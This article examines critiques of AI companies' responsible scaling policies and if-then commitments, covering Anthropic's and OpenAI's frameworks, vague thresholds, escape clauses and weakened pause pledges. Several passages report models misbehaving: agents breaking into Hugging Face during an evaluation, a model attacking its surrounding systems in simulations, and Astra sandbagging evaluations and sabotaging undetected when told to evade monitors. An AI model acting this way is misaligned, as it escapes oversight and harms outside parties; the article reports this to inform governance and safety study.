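# Critiques of if-then commitments and responsible scaling policies as unenforceable self-regulation

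## What if-then commitments are and why companies made them

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if one of its models has a certain dangerous capability, the company will delay building or releasing the model until certain safeguards are in place. The "if" part is called a capability threshold. Several of the largest AI companies have published documents containing such promises, generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents themselves, and no law required them to. Critics have argued since 2023 that promises made this way bind companies very little, and that claim can now be checked against three years of company behaviour.

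### One promise, taken apart

The oldest example is the first version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2.

A model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded on half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. It also reached ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, with something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic started its work on this second threshold, misuse, with biological weapons. It measured the increase in risk against what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks,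 and left rival companies' language models out of that baseline so that a reckless competitor could not weaken the standard for everyone. A model also counted if extra training costing less than 1% of the original training bill would make it dangerous, because Anthropic worried that a thief could do that training and remove the model's refusals of harmful requests.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with a copy run it) well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Before letting anyone use the model, including its own staff, Anthropic had to run automated misuse detection. The model also had to pass red-teaming, meaning that world-class experts failed to extract dangerous help after trying for at least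 many dozens of hours per subject.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safeguards.

Training does not stop neatly at a threshold, so Anthropic added a margin. It would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to make the tests go off while a model was still about a factor of six short of the capability it feared. A model that just missed setting off the alarm could therefore grow at most fourfold before the next test, and four is less than six. If the alarm did go off, one of these things would follow:

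- If the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and keep training.
- If they were not ready and the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until they were.
- If the model was already past the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.
- If Anthropic concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, update the policy and carry on.

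The last of these seems reasonable, because the tests of 2023 were crude and false alarms were likely. It is also the weakest part of the promise, because the company that wants to keep training decides whether the alarm was false. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, and no one outside these bodies had a vote. A designated employee reported to both every quarter on how well the company was complying.

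### Where the idea came from and how far it spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. It explained the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy. METR wanted every such policy to specify which observed capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections the company needed, how it would test, what it would do if a model became too capable for its protections, and how outsiders could verify all this. METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with much of the intellectual design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, for help with the framing.

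A year later Karnofsky made the case for the idea under the name "if-then commitments", in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He credited the term to another paper. Karnofsky is the idea's most prominent defender, but he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He also led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

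OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, they promised not to develop or deploy it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and added that it would "obviously" need regulation alongside it.

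Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, the same number as in March of that year. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists four of the other six original signatories (Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute) as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Publishing a document by a certain date is about the easiest part of the pledge for an outsider to check, and more than a third of the original signatories did not do it. The full text of the pledge, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains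 no penalty for failing to publish.

A company can have a safety framework without having made an if-then commitment. All twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison had provisions for updating the document, but nine had conditions for halting deployment and only eight had conditions for halting development. One of those eight was Anthropic's, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two months later. Even a framework with thresholds and a pause can fail to say which safeguards each threshold requires. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind's first version did not match safeguards to capabilities and left the company to decide case by case.

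### The case for making the promise

In 2024, Karnofsky thought that no existing model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and that nobody could say with confidence when, or whether, one would. He argued that safeguards against such a model are expensive, and that imposing them on every model at once would slow down a lot of harmless work. But waiting until the danger appeared might leave too little time, since good security takes years to build.

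A conditional promise avoids this problem because people who disagree about when the capability will arrive can sign the same text. Someone who expects it next year also expects the safeguards then, while someone who expects it never to arrive expects some testing and little else. Development continues at full speed until tests find the capability. Karnofsky hoped this would attract a much broader coalition than any call for an immediate pause could, although he would have preferred a global, regulation-backed pause if everyone had shared his views.

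Karnofsky also expected the promise to change how companies behave internally. If a company has committed not to release a certain kind of model without strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and it expects to have such a model in two years, it has to hire people to build that protection now. There is some evidence for this in Anthropic (2026), which reported that the company's ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking chemical and biological weapons content, and that it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is a company's account of its own good behaviour, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy. But the claim is about a specific safeguard, and it fits the mechanism Karnofsky described.

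The third benefit was meant to be that voluntary policies would lead to laws. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky described how this might happen. Companies would spend a year or two trying out tests and safeguards, auditors and formal standards would follow, and policymakers could then write rules based on what had proved practical, perhaps as soon as about two years after the paper was written. On this view, a voluntary policy is a prototype, and some of its early content is bound to look silly later.

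The people who designed these policies did not present them as sufficient. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be inadequate and did not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future". It had edited that paragraph a month after publication because readers worried that it would be seen as saying the opposite. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. Christiano took the same position in autumn 2023. He thought a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten, but that companies were unlikely to adopt such policies universally or accept adequate oversight of them. He also noted that Anthropic's own board approved changes to its policy, a weakness that would matter later, and said he would have preferred effective independent oversight.

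The main dispute in 2023 was whether voluntary policies would help or hinder regulation. Opponents feared that governments would read the documents, conclude that companies were already managing the risks, and either do nothing or copy the industry's text into law. Siméon Campos, one of the sharpest critics, called the policies "risk management done wrong". Karnofsky took the concern seriously but thought the danger was fairly low. He argued that industry policies would serve as a minimum where there was political will for strong rules, and that where there was none, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be better than nothing. Christiano said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought the policies made regulation harder. By early 2026, California, New York and the EU had all moved to require by law that large developers publish such frameworks, which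 counts against the prediction that governments would do nothing but does less to address the concern that they would copy the industry's text.

### What "voluntary" and "unenforceable" mean here

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's policy as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting". Anthropic itself chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged whether a model had crossed it. It could also amend the text, including the part about pausing. When these policies began, no statute penalized a company for breaking its own policy. The Seoul pledge changed none of this. Signatories were to define their thresholds and assess their models themselves, with input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", such as their home governments "as appropriate". They could change their approach as long as they explained the change in public.

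The commitments were unenforceable in the sense that no one outside the company had the authority to order it to stop. If a company broke its promise, employees might still object or leave, journalists would write about it, and a board could in principle overrule a chief executive. Much of the original hope rested on pressures like these. Karnofsky conceded the lack of outside authority in the Carnegie Endowment paper, where he listed "little third-party oversight or enforcement" among the framework's limitations and warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also recommended that early policies include escape clauses, which let a company loosen its safeguards if a competitor with no safeguards is about to overtake it.

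The critique of these policies as self-regulation makes three separate claims.

The thresholds are too vague to test. Karnofsky's own illustration was much more specific than "substantially increase the risk". He imagined a malicious person with a college education, no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model's advice gives this person, say, a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. But nobody can run that experiment, because the participants would have to make the weapon. Evaluators use substitutes instead, most often sets of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the questions is probably a poor weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be a good one. The tests are therefore least informative near the threshold, where the company has to decide.

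A commitment to pause matters only when the company would rather not pause, and the company can rewrite the commitment at that point. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026. The number of versions proves little by itself, since improving a policy also means amending it. The important questions are whether the amendments strengthened or weakened the policy, and whether they came just as a requirement was about to constrain the company.

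The policies' designers accepted from the start the claim that nobody outside a company can compel it to comply, though new laws have since changed this in some places. Fixing one of these problems can still leave the others unsolved. For example, a court could hold a company to every word of its published framework and still have no power over a weaker version published the following month.

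## Vague thresholds and missing risk estimates

Safety engineers in most dangerous industries begin by deciding how much harm they will tolerate, and how often. Only then do they choose what to measure. Siméon Campos thought AI companies had skipped the decision and gone straight to the measuring. He made that case in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), published five weeks after Anthropic's first policy took effect. He had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, and several months studying the safety rules of other industries, mainly nuclear power. As he describes it, standard risk management has six steps:

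1. Decide how likely and how severe a harm the project may risk.
2. List everything that could go wrong.
3. Estimate the likelihood and severity of each item, and compare them with the limit.
4. Change the project until every risk is within the limit.
5. Keep watching the risks, including any that the list missed.
6. Report the results, especially to the people who bear the risk.

The limit in step 1 is a risk threshold, meaning the greatest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. One of Campos's examples is a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. A capability threshold contains no such figure, so the reader has to trust that a model just short of it is safe enough. One example in METR's 2023 proposal was a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree work on a bioweapon about as effectively as specialists with PhDs can without AI. Campos asks whether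 it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of those people. Nobody can answer that without first deciding how much risk of a bioweapon is acceptable.

He then compared METR's outline of a good policy with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization.

| Part of a scaling policy | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
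|---|---|---|
| Limits: which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria: how much risk, and of what type, the organisation may take | A scale of likelihood, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
| Protections and evaluation | Risk analysis and evaluation: sources, likelihood, consequences, strength of controls | A systematic search for risks, including those that arise when capabilities combine |
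| Response: pausing if protections lag | Risk treatment: a plan with named people, resources and deadlines | A level of risk that the safeguards have to reach |
| Accountability | Monitoring, recording and reporting | Reports to the people exposed to the risk before deployment |

Campos wanted companies to use capability tests for monitoring, as a check on a risk estimate. He objected that they used the tests instead of estimating risk.

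He admits that ISO 31000 is a low bar and that experts from the medical device industry consider it extremely weak. It also lets the organisation choose its own risk criteria, and its list of acceptable responses includes "retaining the risk by informed decision". A company could comply by writing down that it accepts a 5% chance of disaster. A risk threshold would therefore leave the decision with the company, but others could see the number it had chosen and object to it.

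### What "unlikely" could mean

Anthropic's 2023 policy stated that an ASL-3 model posed no threat of escaping by copying itself, because it was "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" and unlikely to get past even simple security measures. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarming, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a risk below 1 in 1,000.

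The differences grow over time if these are yearly risks. An event with a yearly probability p has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)⁵ of happening at least once in five years, which is about 41% for 1 in 10, 4.9% for 1 in 100, and 0.5% for 1 in 1,000. Anthropic could have used the word correctly to mean any of these three risks.

On a more charitable reading, the model would have to escape and then survive, so two independent chances of 1 in 10 would multiply to 1 in 100. But the chances are probably not independent, since a model capable enough to get past security is also more likely to survive outside.

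Campos cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to keep core damage to about once in 10,000 reactor-years. Utilities ask for once in 100,000, and the best operating plants achieve about once in a million. A single reactor at the regulator's limit has about a 0.05% chance of core damage over five years, a tenth of the lowest figure above. The harms differ, though. Core damage means ruined fuel, which may stay inside the containment building, while an escaped model might do very little harm or a great deal. The nuclear figure also applies to each reactor, so a fleet of 90 that only just met the standard would have core damage about once a century. The comparison therefore can't be used to measure how much more dangerous AI is than nuclear power, but it does show that a regulator can set a numerical risk limit and hold an industry to it.

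One objection is that nobody knows how to calculate such a number for an AI model. Campos replies that the nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1970s, when it had too few accidents to learn a failure rate from, and that it got better at estimating risk with practice. But reactor engineers could build up an estimate from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and AI developers have no comparable list of parts. Campos says that small probabilities are easier to prove for a nuclear plant because people understand how it works. He still argues that "we don't know" counts as a failure in risk management and that the burden of proof stays with the developer.

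This implies that a company that cannot estimate a model's risk should not build it, which demands much more than a better-written policy. The designers of these policies wanted something companies would adopt while the science was still missing, and they accepted that some questions would have no answer yet.

The essay's own risk estimates are informal. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. The answers were several times above 1%, and as high as 5%, but he gave no sample size or method. The lack of a catastrophe since Anthropic switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 is very weak evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, which would still leave about a 93% chance of getting through eighteen months safely.

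He proposed a more careful version of the exercise. An independent body would choose forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a representative range of views. They would estimate the yearly chance that each of five named states steals an ASL-3 model, and the chance that a stolen model leaks or helps someone build a bioweapon. They would also estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident before tests showed that a model had reached the next safety level. The organisers would publish their method but might keep some answers private.

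### Risks that nobody listed

A separate criticism from the one about probabilities is that companies do not search systematically for risks. Campos illustrated this with nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl, where the engineers did not think the accident they had was possible. A company that tests its models for bioweapons skills and self-copying will learn about those dangers but may miss others.

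Companies have since become more methodical about this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if OpenAI can measure it and the potential harm is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability makes sense for setting thresholds, but it leaves out dangers that nobody can yet test for. OpenAI put several of these, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in a separate group for research.

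In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get around sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run or use of a model with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This is fairly good evidence for Campos's point, because OpenAI had identified the hazard but had not worked through all the places where it could arise.

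### A new name, and Hubinger's reply

Campos wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He thought "responsible scaling" prejudged the outcome of safety testing by assuming that scaling would continue. If the yearly risk of catastrophe was 1%, he suggested, "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate. He also wanted each policy to open with a disclaimer that the company had made these commitments alone, in the middle of a race, that it could not show they were sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. He also criticized the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause".

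Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, replied in the comments within hours that he found the essay "very frustrating". Nearly all of it argued that the policies were insufficient, which he accepted and did not think was the source of anyone's disagreement. He thought the question was whether enacting such policies now would make better regulation easier later, which Campos had covered in one short paragraph. Hubinger thought it would, and he expected new opportunities to legislate to keep appearing as AI became more important to the economy. He thought Campos was assuming that dangerous AI would arrive too soon for governments to get a second try.

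Hubinger was right that the essay neglected the politics, and legislators did get further chances. But he concedes the technical point in his reply, and that point affects the politics. If a law holds a company to its own published framework, the framework's vague wording becomes part of the law.

### Did the thresholds get clearer?

Thresholds have not necessarily become more precise as companies gained experience. Anthropic's first policy set a 50% pass mark for its self-copying tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours, according to the policy text quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this version with what *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called "a more flexible and nuanced approach", which borrowed from safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe enough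 to use.

Anthropic now promised to demonstrate later that a model was below a threshold. It made a similar change to its safeguards, describing the objectives they had to meet and promising to show later that it had met them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that Campos founded, considered these changes a step backwards because it had expected the policy to become more specific with time. It also objected that a company under competitive pressure could loosen both standards.

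The old pass mark was less solid than this suggests, because Anthropic set it before finalizing the tasks. It called the 2023 tasks placeholders and warned that they would "almost certainly change substantially". Still, an outsider could have built similar tasks and tried them on a model, while a promise of a future argument is harder to test, so SaferAI seems right on measurability. In the executive summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic also promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", but gave no number for "acceptable".

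### ASL-3: in doubt, and cautious

The looser approach had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. The company could not establish whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold for dangerous weapons capabilities, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

This was a good outcome, and the design that SaferAI criticised may have helped. Anthropic had committed to showing that a model was below the threshold, so uncertainty was a reason to add protections. With a fixed cutoff, a score just below it would have let the company skip them.

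But in this case Anthropic could be cautious and still release the model, because it had safeguards it could switch on. It would be much harder to admit doubt about a threshold whose safeguards nobody knows how to build, because the company would then have to stop.

Anthropic acknowledged the measurement problem when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, describing a "zone of ambiguity" in which the evidence neither rules out a dangerous capability nor confirms it. Karnofsky has also described pressure under the old kind of policy to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. The opposite finding could commit the company to requirements it had no way of meeting. Karnofsky was arguing for the new policy and had a reason to stress the faults of the old one, but this is still an awkward thing for someone at an AI company to admit. Campos worried that outsiders could not hold a company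 to a vague line. Karnofsky's account goes further and suggests that the promise can distort the company's own view of its models.

A numerical risk threshold would not obviously fix that problem. A company that had promised to stop at a 1% risk would be under the same pressure to estimate the risk at 0.9%, and a risk estimate is easier to adjust than a test score.

### Astra: what "halt further development" meant

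OpenAI reached Critical, the top threshold in its Preparedness Framework, in the summer of 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

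OpenAI had not specified those standards when it published the framework in April 2025, but it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out the gap that same month. Its writer also writes AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety practices.

Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in the unreleased model. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws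 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Faced with a vague threshold, OpenAI chose the more cautious option, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

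Its actions are harder to match to the framework. Much of the slowdown concerned reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results:

- After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
- On 7 August it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Work that met them could continue.
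- On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, along with a significant number of other Astra and cybersecurity workloads.
- On 28 August it restarted the large run, four days before it declared Astra Critical.
- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

On a literal reading, OpenAI did not "halt further development", because some development of Astra continued throughout. OpenAI could answer that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate standards, that it announced new controls on the same day as its warning, and that Astra was not officially Critical until September. The wording allows both readings, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide between them.

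The framework was also not the only reason for the slowdown. When the news broke, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework and possibly a first for a leading AI company. Chief executive Sam Altman also presented it as a promise kept, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's capabilities as reasons, and in its September account it said the two-week pause came after the break-in and was meant to allow time to harden the training infrastructure. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That may be true, but a company whose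 agents have just attacked another business has good reason to stop and fix its systems even without a framework.

A smaller measure is better evidence for the framework. Astra played no part in the break-in, but once OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical, it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It had previously required this only for training and evaluations. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The threshold led to a specific and expensive safeguard within a day, as an if-then commitment is supposed to do.

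OpenAI then judged that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities restricted. Some test results were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation run without the usual safeguards and based on the evaluation that led to the break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A week later OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

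One of the main safeguards was monitoring the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. After weighing all this, OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was small enough. It did not publish a probability for that risk or say what probability it would have considered too high.

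## How companies have changed their commitments

When a promise becomes hard to keep, a company that can rewrite it can either keep it or change the text and accept the damage to its reputation. A company that considered only its own interests would keep the promise for as long as doing so hurt it less than changing the text would.

Suppose each week of a pause costs a company $100 million in lost sales and lost ground to rivals, and dropping its pause commitment would cost it $500 million in lost trust. The company would accept a three-week pause, which costs $300 million. But a ten-week pause would cost $1 billion, so the company would save $500 million by dropping the commitment instead. It would keep the commitment only if the pause were shorter than five weeks. Because a company needs a longer pause when its safeguards are further behind its models, it would drop the commitment when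 the danger is greatest.

The example also shows when the company would change its commitment. Suppose that dropping it early, before any dangerous model exists, costs only $200 million because fewer people are paying attention. If the company sees a 50% chance of needing a ten-week pause, waiting has an expected cost of $250 million (half of $500 million), so it does better to rewrite the policy early.

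Companies have motives besides self-interest for amending their commitments. Some of their staff care about the danger itself, and some amendments fix bad rules. Anthropic's early amendments are a mixture of convenient changes and real fixes. When it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of October 2024 extended the interval to six months. It had also failed to design its tests in one area around the promised sixfold safety margin, and the new version dropped that figure. Anthropic disclosed both lapses itself and argued, plausibly, that the short deadline had led to rushed testing.

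In May 2025, shortly before switching on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security against model theft had to stop. The earlier policy had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but the company still narrowed a requirement just as it had to meet it.

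### Escape clauses

METR foresaw in 2023 that a pause commitment could backfire if careful companies stopped while careless ones carried on. It suggested letting a company continue scaling if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of stopping them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. To make the commitment hard to abandon, METR also wanted the company to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

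Campos listed the "white knight clause that kills commitments" among the three biggest failures of these policies. The name suggests a company that sees itself as the rescuer, but every company in a race can see itself that way. If three developers each consider the other two reckless, all three can invoke the clause at once in good faith.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would meet this test, even if no catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would press the US government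 for regulation. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause commitment had no conditions.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI added an escape clause when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

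- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

The reasoning behind the clause is sensible, since strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if anyone can already get help with a weapon from an unprotected one. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful serious rival, so a company could satisfy it by being slightly more careful than that rival. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

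Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, still liked the clause. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but considered a promise to announce the change and share evidence better than nothing. He also thought the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. This is a good argument for escape clauses in general, since a company that cannot openly relax a commitment has more reason to evade it dishonestly.

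OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Stein-Perlman agreed with the change, although he was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception by models. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September.

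OpenAI also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each type of misuse, with no safeguards in place. The 2025 framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses test questions, and mentions fine-tuning for cases such as a planned release of a model's weights. A footnote adds that a fine-tuned or compressed copy of a model below the High threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

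According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored both the old promise about fine-tuning and a promise that independent auditors would check its results. The new text offers outside testing only where OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, which he called "weaker but more honest". The change lowered OpenAI's written standards here, but by his account its practice had never met the old ones.

Other parts became clearer or stricter. The old framework tested safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards on. This proves little, because a model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a jailbreak. OpenAI replaced this test with an assessment of each safeguard, written up in a Safeguards Report. The framework now covers powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and it gives far more attention to models that act against their developers' wishes. Stein-Perlman considered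 the new structure more sensible, but he thought the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by whether each one demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. They borrowed this method from the study of design, where an "affordance" is an action that an object makes possible for someone. They did the sorting separately for OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks that OpenAI tracks with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT.

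The researchers found that OpenAI's framework requests testing for only some of the risks in three of the 24 categories, and requires testing in none. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, but the researchers doubted that it would. They also concluded that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI had deleted that label and attached no safeguards to it.

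The account of who decides is the most useful part of the paper. The headline finding is less informative because the researchers treat the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file", and on that view no voluntary policy could require anything. Deleting an unused label is also weak evidence of encouragement. The researchers wrongly described Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as one of the current leaders of the board's safety committee. They relied on OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of the committee, but Altman had left it that September.

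OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 suggest that a document can affect what a company does even if it guarantees nothing. But the paper establishes that, unless the board steps in, the framework leaves the final decision with the executive who has the most to lose from a delay.

### Anthropic drops the pause

Anthropic once called its pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its responsible scaling policy. As late as May 2025, the company described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that language.

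| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A similar argument, recommended for the whole industry |
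| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Also a Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic changed the starting point for its future safeguards without weakening any already in place. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

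Anthropic amended the new policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still promises delays, but in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that are linked to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

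Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing if it is in a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards. The pressure to cut corners would be strongest in that situation.

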